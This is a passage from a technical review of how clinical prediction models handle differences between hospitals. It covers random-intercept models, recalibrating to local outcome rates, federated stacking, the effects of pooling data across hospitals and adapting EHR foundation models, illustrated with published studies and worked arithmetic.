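Setting every hospital column to zero can make the model treat a new patient as if they came from one of the training hospitals, depending on how the analysts coded the columns. In a logistic regression, analysts usually leave out one hospital's column because the intercept already covers that hospital. A row of zeros then stands for this reference hospital, which may just be the first in the alphabet. In decision trees, zeros send the patient down the "no" branch at every split on a hospital column. If a tree has already split on three of four hospitals, the new patient ends up with the patients of the fourth. The next tree may group the patient with patients from a different hospital.

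A safer approach is to run the model on the patient's data once with each known hospital's identifier and average the predictions. This works with any model, but it assumes the new hospital is the same kind as the known ones. That assumption would be doubtful for ARMD-Predict at a community hospital, since all four of its health systems are academic.

### The average hospital and the average over hospitals

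In a random-intercept model, the hospital offsets have mean zero and standard deviation σ. Analysts can set a new hospital's offset to zero, which gives the risk at an average hospital. Or they can calculate the risk for every possible offset and average the results, weighting each by how likely the offset is, which gives a different answer.

Suppose a patient's log-odds without any offset are −2, and σ is 1. At an average hospital, the patient's risk is 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. At a hospital one standard deviation below average, it is 4.7%, about 7 percentage points lower. At a hospital one standard deviation above average, it is 26.9%, 15 points higher. High-risk hospitals therefore raise the average risk by more than low-risk hospitals reduce it, and the average over all hospitals is about 15%.

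Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues (2018), in *Does ignoring clustering in multicenter data influence the performance of prediction models?*, give an approximation that avoids the integral:

logit(average risk) ≈ f(x) / √(1 + c²σ²), where c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588.

With σ = 1 the denominator is 1.16, so the log-odds become −1.72 and the risk 15.1%. Numerical integration gives 15.5%.

The approximation also shows that averaging moves every prediction towards 50%. An ordinary logistic regression on the pooled patients, with no hospital columns, has nearly the same effect. Its predictions are too close to 50% at an average hospital, where fewer than 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome, and more than 80% of those with a predicted risk of 80% do.

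The 11.9% figure is right for an average hospital, and 15% is right on average for patients from many hospitals. Neither is a good forecast for any one new hospital, because with σ = 1 this patient's risk would be between 2% and 49% at 95% of hospitals. Both methods rank a new hospital's patients in the same order, so the choice between them cannot change the AUROC there.

A σ of 1 is large. Statisticians often express the spread as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in risk that lies between hospitals. On the logit scale it is σ²/(σ² + π²/3), which is 23% here. In Bouwmeester and colleagues' study of nausea after surgery, σ² was only 0.15. At that value, the same patient's average risk would be 12.5%, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

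### Tests with known and new hospitals

Bouwmeester and colleagues tested their models on 1,458 patients of 19 anaesthetists who were not in the training data. The random-intercept model, with its offset set to zero, had no advantage over the ordinary regression, with an overall AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.68. Both models predicted slightly too little nausea.

They also simulated 100 hospitals, trained models on 1,000 patients from 20 of them, and tested the models on all 100. With an ICC of 15%, the two models had the same AUROC but differed in their calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, a slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The ordinary regression had a slope of 0.97 across all patients together and 1.15 within hospitals. For the random-intercept model with a zero offset, the slopes were 0.83 and 0.99. Each model was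 right for one purpose and wrong for the other, as the arithmetic predicts. (Bouwmeester and colleagues call the zero-offset prediction "marginal". Later papers use that word for the average over hospitals.)

The simulation by Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues shows how much a hospital gains from its own offset. They created 20 hospitals with about 20,000 patients and an ICC of 20%, drew 1,000 training samples, and tested each model on the remaining patients of the same 20 hospitals. They then estimated how far each hospital's predictions were too high or too low on the logit scale. The variance of this miscalibration across hospitals was 0.83 with the offset set to zero and 0.05 with each hospital's own offset.

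That test included only known hospitals. *Developing risk models for multicenter data using standard logistic regression* (Falconieri, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) simulated 200 hospitals, trained on 5 or 50 of them, and tested on known and new hospitals together. With an ICC of 20% and 50 training hospitals of 200 patients each, using the known offsets reduced the variance of the errors from 0.87 to 0.67. Roughly this reduction would be expected if the errors nearly vanished at the 50 known hospitals and stayed the same at the 150 new ones. With five training hospitals, using the known offsets reduced the variance only from 0.89 to 0.88.

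When nothing is known about a new hospital, Falconieri and colleagues recommend a random-intercept model with the offset set to zero. On average, it gave the right calibration slope within hospitals, even when the true offsets were far from normally distributed. The errors are still large. With a variance of 0.87, the predicted odds at a typical new hospital are too high or too low by a factor of about 2.5.

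Another difficulty is that a random-intercept model assumes that offsets and predictors are unrelated. This is false if hospitals with high offsets also have more patients with a certain risk factor, for example because other hospitals refer such patients to them. Meisner, in *Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies*, calls these models "generally inadequate" and prefers fixed intercepts, which don't need this assumption. But fixed intercepts don't provide an average to use at a new hospital. Falconieri and colleagues used the plain mean of the known hospitals' intercepts, which gives a hospital with 50 patients the same weight as one with 5,000.

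Falconieri and colleagues simulated such a link between offsets and predictors and found only slight errors in the average slope. For single hospitals, however, the variance of the errors was 1.68 with the offset set to zero, compared with 1.24 for ordinary regression. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient of the risk factor had absorbed part of the difference between hospitals, so hospitals with many patients who had the risk factor got higher predictions. This weakens the case for the zero offset at hospitals whose patients reflect local referral habits.

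A known offset can also go out of date. Wynants, Vergouwe and colleagues fitted models of ovarian cancer to data from 3,506 women at 21 hospitals and tested them on later patients at 15 of these. The share of tumours that were malignant had risen at 12 of the 15. Predictions were too low by 0.27 on the logit scale with the hospitals' own offsets and by 0.48 with a zero offset. The old offsets therefore helped, but the model needs recalibration even at hospitals it was trained on.

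### Similar hospitals and hospital descriptors

If a new hospital resembles a known one, analysts can borrow the known hospital's offset. *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models* (Debray, Moons and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 12 studies of suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in which 1,897 of 10,014 patients had a clot. The researchers left out each study in turn and compared the number of clots the model predicted there with the actual number.

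When the model used two weak predictors (sex, and recent surgery or bed rest) and the average intercept, it predicted at least 20% too many clots in four studies and at least 20% too few in three. Using the intercept from the study with the most similar patients was no better. In one case, a study with a clot rate of 13% was matched to one with a rate of 39%, and the model predicted three times as many clots as occurred. Matching studies by clot rate worked well unless no other study had a similar rate.

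Even that success depended on weak predictors. When Debray and colleagues used four mostly stronger predictors, including the D-dimer blood test, matching on the clot rate led the model to predict between 0.44 and 2.03 times the true number of clots. Two hospitals can have the same outcome rate because one has sicker patients and the other has a higher offset. With strong predictors, the model already accounts for the sicker patients.

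Another option is to give the model descriptors of the hospital. ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, takes the type of hospital (cancer centre or other) as an input, but one yes/no descriptor can explain only part of how hospitals differ. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues, 2025) used ADNEX as its example, with 2,489 patients at 17 hospitals. Overall, ADNEX underestimated the risk, and its calibration still varied considerably between hospitals.

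Using descriptors also requires many training hospitals. Four hospitals supply only four values of any descriptor, so a flexible model can use those values as hospital identifiers. If the descriptor is the outcome rate and the highest rate in training was 20%, a decision tree will treat a hospital with a rate of 40% as if its rate were 20%. Descriptors can also be missing at new hospitals, as they were in a study of cardiac surgery.

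Some machine-learning researchers derive the descriptor from the patients. In marginal transfer learning, the model receives an extra input that summarises many unlabelled patients from the same hospital, and this summary can also be computed at a new hospital. Müller and colleagues studied this approach as context-aware domain generalisation. As with a site indicator, the summary can help only if similar patients have different risks at different hospitals. The mix of patients at a new hospital must also carry information about that difference, and some of the training hospitals must have similar mixes. The thrombosis studies suggest that these conditions are hard to meet, because the studies with the most similar patients often had very different baseline risks.

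### Adjusting to the local outcome rate

The optional adjustment in the ARMD-Predict web application needs only the local resistance rate, which a hospital can take from its antibiogram:

logit(p_local) = logit(p) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local).

Here p is the model's prediction, π_train is the outcome rate in the training data, and π_local is the rate at the new hospital. The formula is Bayes' rule written in odds. A patient's odds of resistance are the overall odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the patient's features are in resistant cases than in others. Subtracting logit(π_train) leaves the log of the likelihood ratio, and adding logit(π_local) combines it with the local rate.

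Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk, the training rate was 20%, and the local rate is 40%. The predicted odds are 0.43 and the training odds are 0.25, so the likelihood ratio is 1.71. Multiplying this by the local odds of 0.67 gives odds of 1.14, or a risk of 53%. If the hospital instead used an outdated local rate of 30% from last year's antibiogram, it would underestimate the risk at 42%.

The formula assumes label shift. That holds at the invented hospital C in the earlier table, but not at hospital B, where only the mix of patients differs from hospital A. The model from A was already right at B, and the formula spoils it:

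| | B, earlier resistant culture | B, none | C, earlier resistant culture | C, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 50% | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Model from hospital A, unchanged | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| After the outcome-rate formula | 67% | 18% | 21% | 3% |
| With predictors centred on local averages | 51% | 11% | 29% | 4% |
| Shifted until the average prediction equals the local rate | 50% | 10% | 21% | 3% |

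The fourth row shows a method from Debray and colleagues that also needs the local average of each predictor. It sets the intercept to logit(π_local) and enters each predictor as a difference from its local average. With the two weak predictors of thrombosis, this was the best method, and the ratio of predicted to actual clots was between 1.00 and 1.03 in all 12 studies. With the four stronger predictors, which ten of the studies had measured, the ratio was between 1.13 and 1.68.

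Debray and colleagues attribute this failure to predictors whose effects differed between studies. But such differences should produce errors in both directions, and the method predicted too many clots in all ten studies, so part of the excess probably comes from the method itself. It assigns a patient with average predictors a risk equal to the overall rate. When predictors are strong and the outcome is uncommon, that patient's actual risk is lower than the overall rate, because a few high-risk patients raise it. At hospital C, where the predictor has the same effect as at A, the method overestimates the number of resistant infections by 44%.

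A hospital with unlabelled records can avoid this error by running the model on its past patients and shifting all the log-odds by the same amount until the average prediction equals the known outcome rate. As the last row of the table shows, this leaves the model unchanged at B and corrects it at C. The method still assumes that the predictors have the same effects as elsewhere, and that the outcome rate comes from the same kind of patients as the records.

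### ARMD-Predict's test of the adjustment

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the outcome-rate formula by leaving out one hospital at a time. They recalibrated each model on patients held back at the three training systems, then applied it to the fourth with and without the formula's adjustment. The adjustment reduced the calibration error (ECE) in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and hospital, and the mean ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.033.

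As expected, the gain was larger where the resistance rate differed more from the training rate. In the five combinations with a difference of at least 3 percentage points, the mean ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.037, and four of the five improved. The figures imply a fall from about 0.038 to 0.032 in the other 15. Across all 20, about three quarters of the original error remained after the adjustment. A wrong outcome rate can't explain this remaining error, because the team calculated the true π_local from the same patients they tested the model on. A real hospital would have only an earlier antibiogram, so its gain would probably be smaller.

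The four hospitals had fairly similar resistance rates, so the team also resampled the test patients to create larger differences. At a local resistance rate of 40%, the adjustment reduced the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. This test is weaker than it seems because the resampling changed the proportion of resistant cases but kept the distribution of predictions within each group the same, as the formula assumes. It shows how large the benefit can be under pure label shift, but hospitals with 40% resistance may differ in other ways too.

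The team recommends choosing the period of the antibiogram in advance, fixing the rate before the evaluation starts, and then monitoring the average prediction and the calibration slope. The slope needs monitoring because the formula changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which leaves the slope unchanged.

### Refitting the intercept and slope

With recorded outcomes, a hospital can estimate the correction directly. It fits a logistic regression with the model's prediction as the only input:

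logit(p_local) = α + β · logit(p).

The simplest version fixes β at 1 and estimates only α. The outcome-rate formula is a special case that calculates α from the two rates. If the hospital estimates α from patients' outcomes instead, it does not have to know why its risk differs, so the method would work at both hospital B and hospital C. Estimating β as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. Recalibration with a positive β keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot repair a model that ranks them badly. If the predictors have different effects at the new hospital, the hospital has to refit the model rather than recalibrate it.

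There is no agreed number of outcomes for recalibration. Debray and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that validation studies should have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. This is a sensible starting point for recalibration too, because a validation study estimates the same α and β. If the true rate is 20% and the model gives everyone the same prediction, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected risk would be roughly 17% to 24% with 100 outcomes among 500 patients, and 13% to 29% with 20 outcomes among 100 patients.

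Estimating the slope, β, usually takes more data than estimating the intercept, especially for a weak model, whose predictions don't vary much. In the thrombosis studies, the standard error of β for the model with two weak predictors was 0.69 in a study with about 26 clots and 0.18 in one with about 400. For the model with four predictors, it was 0.22 and 0.07 in the same two studies. A hospital with a few dozen outcomes would therefore do better to leave β at 1.

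For antibiotics, the wait depends on the drug. In ARMD-Predict's test data for inpatient urine cultures, 13.5% of ceftriaxone results showed resistance, so a similar hospital would need about 740 tests to collect 100 resistant results. For meropenem, 1.2% showed resistance, so the hospital would need more than 8,000 tests.

A hospital can start using its own outcomes before it has the full number. A random-intercept model can start from the average offset and move towards the local estimate as data arrive, as it does for small hospitals in the pool. For a hospital with 50 patients, ten of whom had the outcome, a standard approximation gives the local estimate 87% of the weight if hospitals differ as much as in the simulations with an ICC of 20%, and 55% if they differ as little as the anaesthetists did. The starting point can also come from local experts, who may know that their hospital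 treats unusually resistant infections. In a simulation, *Diagnostic models applied in new clusters with informative priors* (2023) found that adding simulated knowledge of this kind made predictions more accurate in new groups of patients.

Barreñada and colleagues found a similar advantage in using other hospitals' data to estimate flexible calibration curves, which can bend, unlike the straight line defined by α and β. They generated a million artificial patients for each of ten hospitals and tried to recover each hospital's true curve for ADNEX from small samples. When a random forest generated the artificial outcomes, curves that also used the other hospitals' data were more accurate below 500 outcomes per hospital, while curves based only on the hospital's own data were better above that.

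## How well pooled models predict at old and new hospitals

About one patient in four develops acute kidney injury after heart surgery. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared how well pooled and local models predict this injury.

### Kidney injury after heart surgery

Cao and colleagues studied 66,166 operations at 31 US hospitals. They trained a pooled model on 43,926 operations at 23 hospitals, and a local model at each hospital that had enough cases. They tested these models on 18,132 operations from the following two years, mostly at the same hospitals. They also set aside four hospitals, with 4,108 operations, to test the pooled model at new ones. All the models used decision trees and 426 inputs from before, during and shortly after surgery. One input was whether the hospital was academic, but the team does not mention a separate input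 for each hospital.

The table gives the AUROC for kidney injury of any severity. It includes three ways of combining local models without pooling records.

| | Later patients, mostly at known hospitals | Four new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Local models | 0.770 | – |
| Federated stacking | 0.826 | 0.865 |
| Federated stacking with hospital descriptors | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Average of the local models, weighted by hospital size | 0.841 | 0.866 |
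| Pooled model | 0.856 | 0.882 |

The 0.770 figure probably makes the local models look worse than they are. To calculate it, the team ranked patients from all hospitals together, although each hospital's scores came from a different model. If one hospital's model overestimates risk, its healthy patients can rank above injured patients from elsewhere, even if every model ranks its own hospital's patients well. The figure also leaves out hospitals that had no local model, so it doesn't cover quite the same patients as the other rows.

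Comparing the models within each hospital avoids both problems. At all 23 hospitals in this comparison, a model that drew on data from several hospitals still had the highest AUROC for every severity of injury, although the advantage over the local model was small at the largest hospitals. Five of the 23 had too few earlier cases to train a local model for any kidney injury, and at four of these the pooled model's AUROC was above 0.80. The team did not test whether each difference was larger than expected by chance, so some of the small differences may not be real.

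A small pool can be useful. When Cao and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen sets of hospitals, increasing the number of hospitals from 1 to 4 produced about half the gain of increasing it from 1 to 23.

The pooled model's AUROC was higher at the four new hospitals than at the known ones, but the new hospitals' patients may have been easier to rank by risk. They had fewer other illnesses, and 18.6% developed kidney injury, compared with 28.8% of the later patients at the known hospitals. Nobody trained local models at the new hospitals for comparison, so the higher AUROC doesn't show that the pooled model suited them better. A model can score higher on new data and still do worse than one trained locally. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, while a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824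 on MIMIC.

The study's main gap is that Cao and colleagues did not check calibration at each hospital. Predicted and observed risks agreed well across all hospitals together, but rates of kidney injury ranged from 23.6% to 34.0% in the middle half of the hospitals, so overestimates at some hospitals could have cancelled out underestimates at others.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital, using data from half of 46 eICU hospitals, and tested it at the other half. In cross-validation on the training hospitals, the number of deaths was almost exactly what the model predicted. At individual new hospitals, deaths ranged from 56% to 143% of the number predicted, and the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933.

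### Federated stacking

Federated stacking is a form of federated learning. The version that Cao and colleagues developed has four steps:

1. Each hospital divides its patients into a training set and a weighting set, and trains a local model on the training set.
2. A central server collects the local models and sends all of them to every hospital.
3. Each hospital runs all the models on its weighting set and returns the predictions, together with the patients' outcomes.
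4. The server trains a second model, the meta-model, which turns the local models' predictions for a patient into one final prediction.

The hospitals exchange models only once, whereas most federated methods need many rounds. Some information about individual patients still leaves the hospital, because the server receives predictions and an outcome for each patient in the weighting set.

Stacking had an AUROC about 0.03 lower than pooling at known hospitals and about 0.02 lower at new ones. It still beat most local models. Only one hospital's own model did better than the stacked model at predicting kidney injury of any severity, though five did better for moderate or severe injury. The meta-model added little, since an average of the local models, weighted by how many patients each was trained on, did better for injury of any severity at known hospitals and equally well at new ones. Cao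 and colleagues attribute this to the hospitals being similar, and expect the meta-model to be more useful in a more varied network.

Adding four hospital descriptors to the meta-model raised the AUROC at known hospitals from 0.826 to 0.832, a difference well within the margin of error. The descriptors were whether the hospital was academic and its rates of three grades of kidney injury. The three rates could also have acted as a site indicator, which can raise an AUROC across hospitals without improving the ranking of patients within any one hospital.

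At the new hospitals, the descriptors made almost no difference (0.865 without them and 0.862 with them). But the team had set the new hospitals' injury rates to missing, so the only descriptor left was whether the hospital was academic. In practice, a new hospital could often calculate its rates from past records, but the study doesn't show whether supplying them would help.

### How much data the hospital has

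Small hospitals gained most from pooling in Cao and colleagues' study, and other studies have tried to find the point at which a hospital no longer needs outside data. Johnson and colleagues trained local models on increasing numbers of patients from the largest of their new hospitals. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 with the first few hundred patients to 0.796 with 2,400, but was still below the 0.849 of the model from the other hospitals.

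Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, reached a very different answer for a university hospital in Dresden. They predicted death in intensive care from 28 routine measurements, and compared models trained on Dresden patients alone with models that also used 55,832 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The Boston data stopped helping once there were enough Dresden patients:

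| Model | Dresden patients needed | Deaths among them, at Dresden's rate of 5.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | About 500 | About 30 |
| Explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input | About 1,250 | About 70 |
| XGBoost | About 4,250 | About 240 |

Flexible models have more to learn, so it makes sense that outside data keeps helping them even when there is more local data. But Johnson and colleagues also used logistic regression, and their local model was still behind with nearly five times as many patients. The number of deaths explains only part of this. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) reports a death rate of only 1.9% at the same hospital. At that rate, 2,400 patients would include about 46 deaths, which is still more than were needed at Dresden.

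Two other differences probably matter. Johnson and colleagues' model had 82 inputs, so it needed more data to fit. Their outside data also came from many US hospitals in the same telemedicine programme as the target, while Dresden's came from one hospital in another country.

The way Bohlen and colleagues pooled the data may also have favoured the local models. With 500 Dresden patients in the training data, Boston patients outnumbered them by more than 100 to 1, so a logistic regression fitted to both groups would be almost entirely a Boston model. Giving local patients more weight, or letting some coefficients differ between hospitals, might have kept the outside data useful at larger numbers of local patients. In 2014, *A Study in Transfer Learning* used 132,853 admissions to three hospitals to predict infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium. Models that used all the data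 but were fitted to one target hospital consistently did best. Whether local data alone worked better than outside data alone depended on the hospital.

A hospital with plenty of data may gain almost nothing in AUROC from ordinary pooling. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), pooling three large sources raised the mean AUROC of a decision-tree model by only 0.002 over local training. According to *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, a hospital with very few local patients should use the outside model as it is, one with more should adapt that model, and one with more still can train on its own data alone.

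### How similar the hospitals are

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* was an early test of pooling data across countries. It used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four sources: eICU and MIMIC in the US, one Dutch hospital and one Swiss hospital. The researchers trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. When they tested a model trained on one source on data from another, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.2.

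Models trained on three sources usually predicted about as well at the fourth as the best model trained on only one of those three. This is still useful because a new hospital rarely knows in advance which source would suit it best. The researchers suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a hospital similar to the new one. However, the pooled models often overestimated risks, so they needed recalibration.

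The study also tested five training methods designed to make models generalise, and none consistently beat ordinary pooling. The largest gain came from a method that penalises a model when its errors differ between sources. For kidney injury, it raised the AUROC at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it at the other three sources by 0.05 to 0.15. A hospital without outcome data could not have known whether the method would help or hurt.

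Later work has been slightly more encouraging. Although GroupDRO did not help ARMD-Predict, anchor regression often brought small gains in intensive care, especially on the datasets least like the training data. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) suggests that a small local sample helps more than a more sophisticated training method without one. The paper's method combines models from several sites, giving more weight to models from sites where the predictors have similar effects to those at the target site. With a small target sample, it predicted the onset of dementia as well as or better than a pooled model at nine of ten sites, but without target data, ordinary pooling was hard to improve on.

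Choosing similar hospitals for the pool is another option. Shen and colleagues trained models on 1,500 stays from each of 12 eICU hospitals, then added data from other hospitals. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUROC for predicting death by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

To measure similarity, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more confidently it identified a hospital's patients, the less useful that hospital's data tended to be, though the correlation was weak (−0.30). Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not reliably predict how useful the data would be. At one hospital, local data alone gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. These differences are uncertain because each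 test set had only 400 stays, or 20 to 40 deaths at a death rate of 5% to 10%. A neural network was also less sensitive to which hospitals were added, and at another hospital it improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

The same measurement can relate to the risk of death differently at two hospitals, even when their patients look similar. Bohlen and colleagues found that the ranges of the inputs in Dresden and Boston overlapped by more than 90%, yet some of the relations between inputs and death were reversed. In Dresden, a low recorded concentration of inhaled oxygen was associated with a lower risk of death, probably because staff entered 21%, the concentration in room air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. The Boston models associated low values with a higher risk. Albumin, a blood protein, had similar values at both hospitals, but higher levels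 predicted survival in Boston and death in Dresden. Heart rate and carbon dioxide had much the same relation to death at both. Plotting a model's relations before using it lets local doctors spot the ones that make no sense at their hospital.

A pool may also be unsuitable for just one group of patients. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, predicted death or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. They trained a model on pooled data from two Dutch hospitals and tested it at a third, an academic hospital in Amsterdam. The pooled model's AUROC there was 0.711, compared with 0.697 and 0.705 for models trained on each of the two hospitals separately, and 0.765 for the Amsterdam hospital's own model.

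Splitting the Amsterdam patients into two groups shows where the loss came from:

| | Cardiac surgery | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of death or return | 2.2% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Average prediction of the pooled model | 6.8% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| AUROC of the pooled model | 0.759 | 0.666 | 0.711 |
| AUROC of the local model | 0.773 | 0.681 | 0.765 |

Within each group, the pooled model ranked patients nearly as well as the local one. But it predicted three times the true risk for cardiac surgery patients, so it ranked too many of them above other patients at higher risk. One of the two training hospitals did no cardiac surgery, and at the other these patients had about twice the risk of those in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam hospital would need a separate adjustment for cardiac surgery rather than a change to the whole hospital's intercept, because the predictions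 for its other patients were already about right.

### What the model predicts

Some outcomes depend more than others on how a hospital works. Cao and colleagues defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, using international criteria, and the most important input was the first creatinine measurement after surgery. Both rely on a laboratory test that should mean much the same at any hospital, which probably helped the pooled model transfer.

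The Dynamic Criticality Index predicts whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward in the next 6 to 30 hours. Its developers trained it on records from many US hospitals, and it had an AUROC of about 0.95 on other patients from the same database. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024) applied it to a children's hospital in Washington, DC, that had supplied none of the data. The AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.545, close to chance. At the standard cut-off, the models detected fewer than 1% of the periods that children spent in intensive care. When the team trained new models on the hospital's own records, with the same inputs and methods, the AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.944.

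Patel and colleagues blame local policy. At the Washington hospital, every child who needs hourly neurological checks goes to intensive care, as does every child under three who needs continuous medication to open the airways. Other hospitals may treat the same children on a ward. Bed numbers and staffing also affect where a child goes.

These differences could reduce the AUROC, but it is surprising that they would reduce it to chance. Very sick children go to intensive care at any hospital, and the model should have recognised at least some of them. An error in matching the hospital's data to the model's inputs could also reduce the AUROC to chance, and its effect would also disappear when the team trained new models. The study does not rule out such an error, so it is strong evidence for testing a pooled model locally before using it, but weaker evidence about how much admission policies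 matter.

Bohlen and colleagues' results also suggest that models transfer less well when they predict outcomes under a hospital's control. When the team moved models from Boston to Dresden, the AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.10 for death but by 0.15 to 0.20 for a stay of at least a week. From Dresden to Boston, the AUROC for length of stay fell by only 0.01 to 0.09. The team suspects that the two hospitals decide on discharge differently, though this alone doesn't explain why the losses were so unequal in the two directions.

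### When one hospital has more disease than another

Pooling can also do harm by teaching a model to use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. Compton, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *When More is Less* (2023), using four collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They trained one model on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both models at the two hospitals.

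They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded accuracy in the group where the model was least accurate. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this figure in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though that hospital was also in the test.

If pneumonia is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B, a model that can recognise the hospital from the image can improve its overall accuracy by predicting pneumonia more often at A and less often at B. It will then do better on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, but worse on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. The damage tended to be greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

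To fix this, they removed patients without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. This improved 45 of the 47 cases, but the two-hospital model then beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had already helped, probably because it discarded data. It also makes the disease look more common than it is, so the predicted risks need correcting.

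A model can have low worst-group accuracy even when its predicted risks are correct. If pneumonia is rarer at hospital B than at hospital A, a well-calibrated model may give B's patients lower risks than similar patients at A. With one cut-off for both hospitals, the model will miss more of B's cases. The hospital is a harmful shortcut only if the difference in rates is not real or does not last.

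### Harmonised features and text

Whether pooling helps can depend on the format of the records. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* compared several formats on seven datasets from the US, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. The researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as death, length of stay, kidney injury and abnormal laboratory results, using each dataset separately and all seven together. The table gives the average AUROC.

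| Format of the records | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 48 harmonised variables | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| All recorded events, as each hospital's own codes | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| All recorded events, as text translated into English | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Pooling made the results worse on all seven datasets when the models used harmonised variables, and better on all seven when they used text. The researchers think that 48 variables leave a model too little to learn from other hospitals. The results in the second row suggest that more information alone isn't enough. Those models received all the recorded events, but they treated a drug with a different code at each hospital as several unrelated drugs. With text, a model can match entries that describe the same thing.

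The best pooled text model was only 0.008 ahead of the harmonised models trained on one dataset each. It also had access to events from before the patient entered intensive care, so the text format may not account for the whole gain. Every test dataset was part of the training pool, and the researchers saved the version of the pooled model that worked best on each one. The results therefore apply to hospitals already in the pool, with a small amount of local tuning.

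The researchers also tested how well models transfer to a new dataset by training each one on one dataset and then fine-tuning it on 10% of the training data from another. Text and harmonised variables now did about equally well on average, so the main advantage of text in this setting was that it saved manual work.

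## Adapting a shared foundation model at one hospital

A hospital that adopts a foundation model starts with weights trained elsewhere on other patients' records. It has to convert its own records to the model's input format and decide how much of the model to change. Then it can fit, calibrate and test its own version.

### From a patient's record to a prediction

Suppose a 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a urinary infection. Software turns her record into tokens, the separate units that the model takes as input:

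| Event in the record | Token |
|---|---|
| Woman aged 72 | FEMALE, then AGE 70–79 |
| Arrives in the emergency department | ARRIVE emergency |
| Doctor orders a urine culture | ORDER urine culture |
| Creatinine result of 1.9 mg/dL | CREATININE group 9 |
| Nurse gives ceftriaxone | DRUG ceftriaxone |

The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. A token for a number usually represents a range of values. In this example, the developer has divided all creatinine results in the training data into ten groups of equal size, and 1.9 falls in the ninth. A second hospital has to use the same cut-offs. If it calculated its own, the same token would stand for a different creatinine level there. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, researchers set 1,344 tokens and their cut-offs using Boston data, then reused them unchanged at two Chicago health systems.

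During pretraining, the model receives the tokens in order and gives a probability to every possible next token. After the ceftriaxone, it might give 40% to a move to a ward and 2% to a move to intensive care. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

−log P(next token | all earlier tokens).

This penalty is 0.9 if the woman goes to a ward and 3.9 if she goes to intensive care. Some models, such as SurvivEHR for primary-care records, instead predict the time until an event.

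Developers often join all patients' sequences end to end and train on segments of the combined sequence, which gives patients with long records the most influence. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) controlled how much each patient contributed and stopped the model from using one patient's events to predict another's. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among patients with and without the outcome, rose by 3.7%. A hospital that continues the pretraining on its own records must also choose how to combine patients' sequences.

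Most of these models are transformers, neural networks whose layers combine each token with the tokens before it. The patient representation, g(x), is the list of numbers that the last layer outputs at the patient's latest event. The list typically has 768 numbers, which a task head turns into a risk.

The model can also predict without a head. Placidi and colleagues had the model generate 20 continuations of each patient's history and used the share that contained the outcome as the predicted risk. A new hospital could do this without recorded outcomes. But 20 continuations only allow risks in steps of 5 percentage points, and the predictions would still reflect the event rates of the hospital where the model was pretrained.

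### Obtaining the weights and mapping the codes

The hospital needs the weights, the vocabulary and the software that produces the tokens, under a licence that covers its intended use. CLMBR-T-base, a model with public weights, has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. Its vocabulary is the 65,536 most frequent codes in those records, and the software drops any event whose code is not in the vocabulary.

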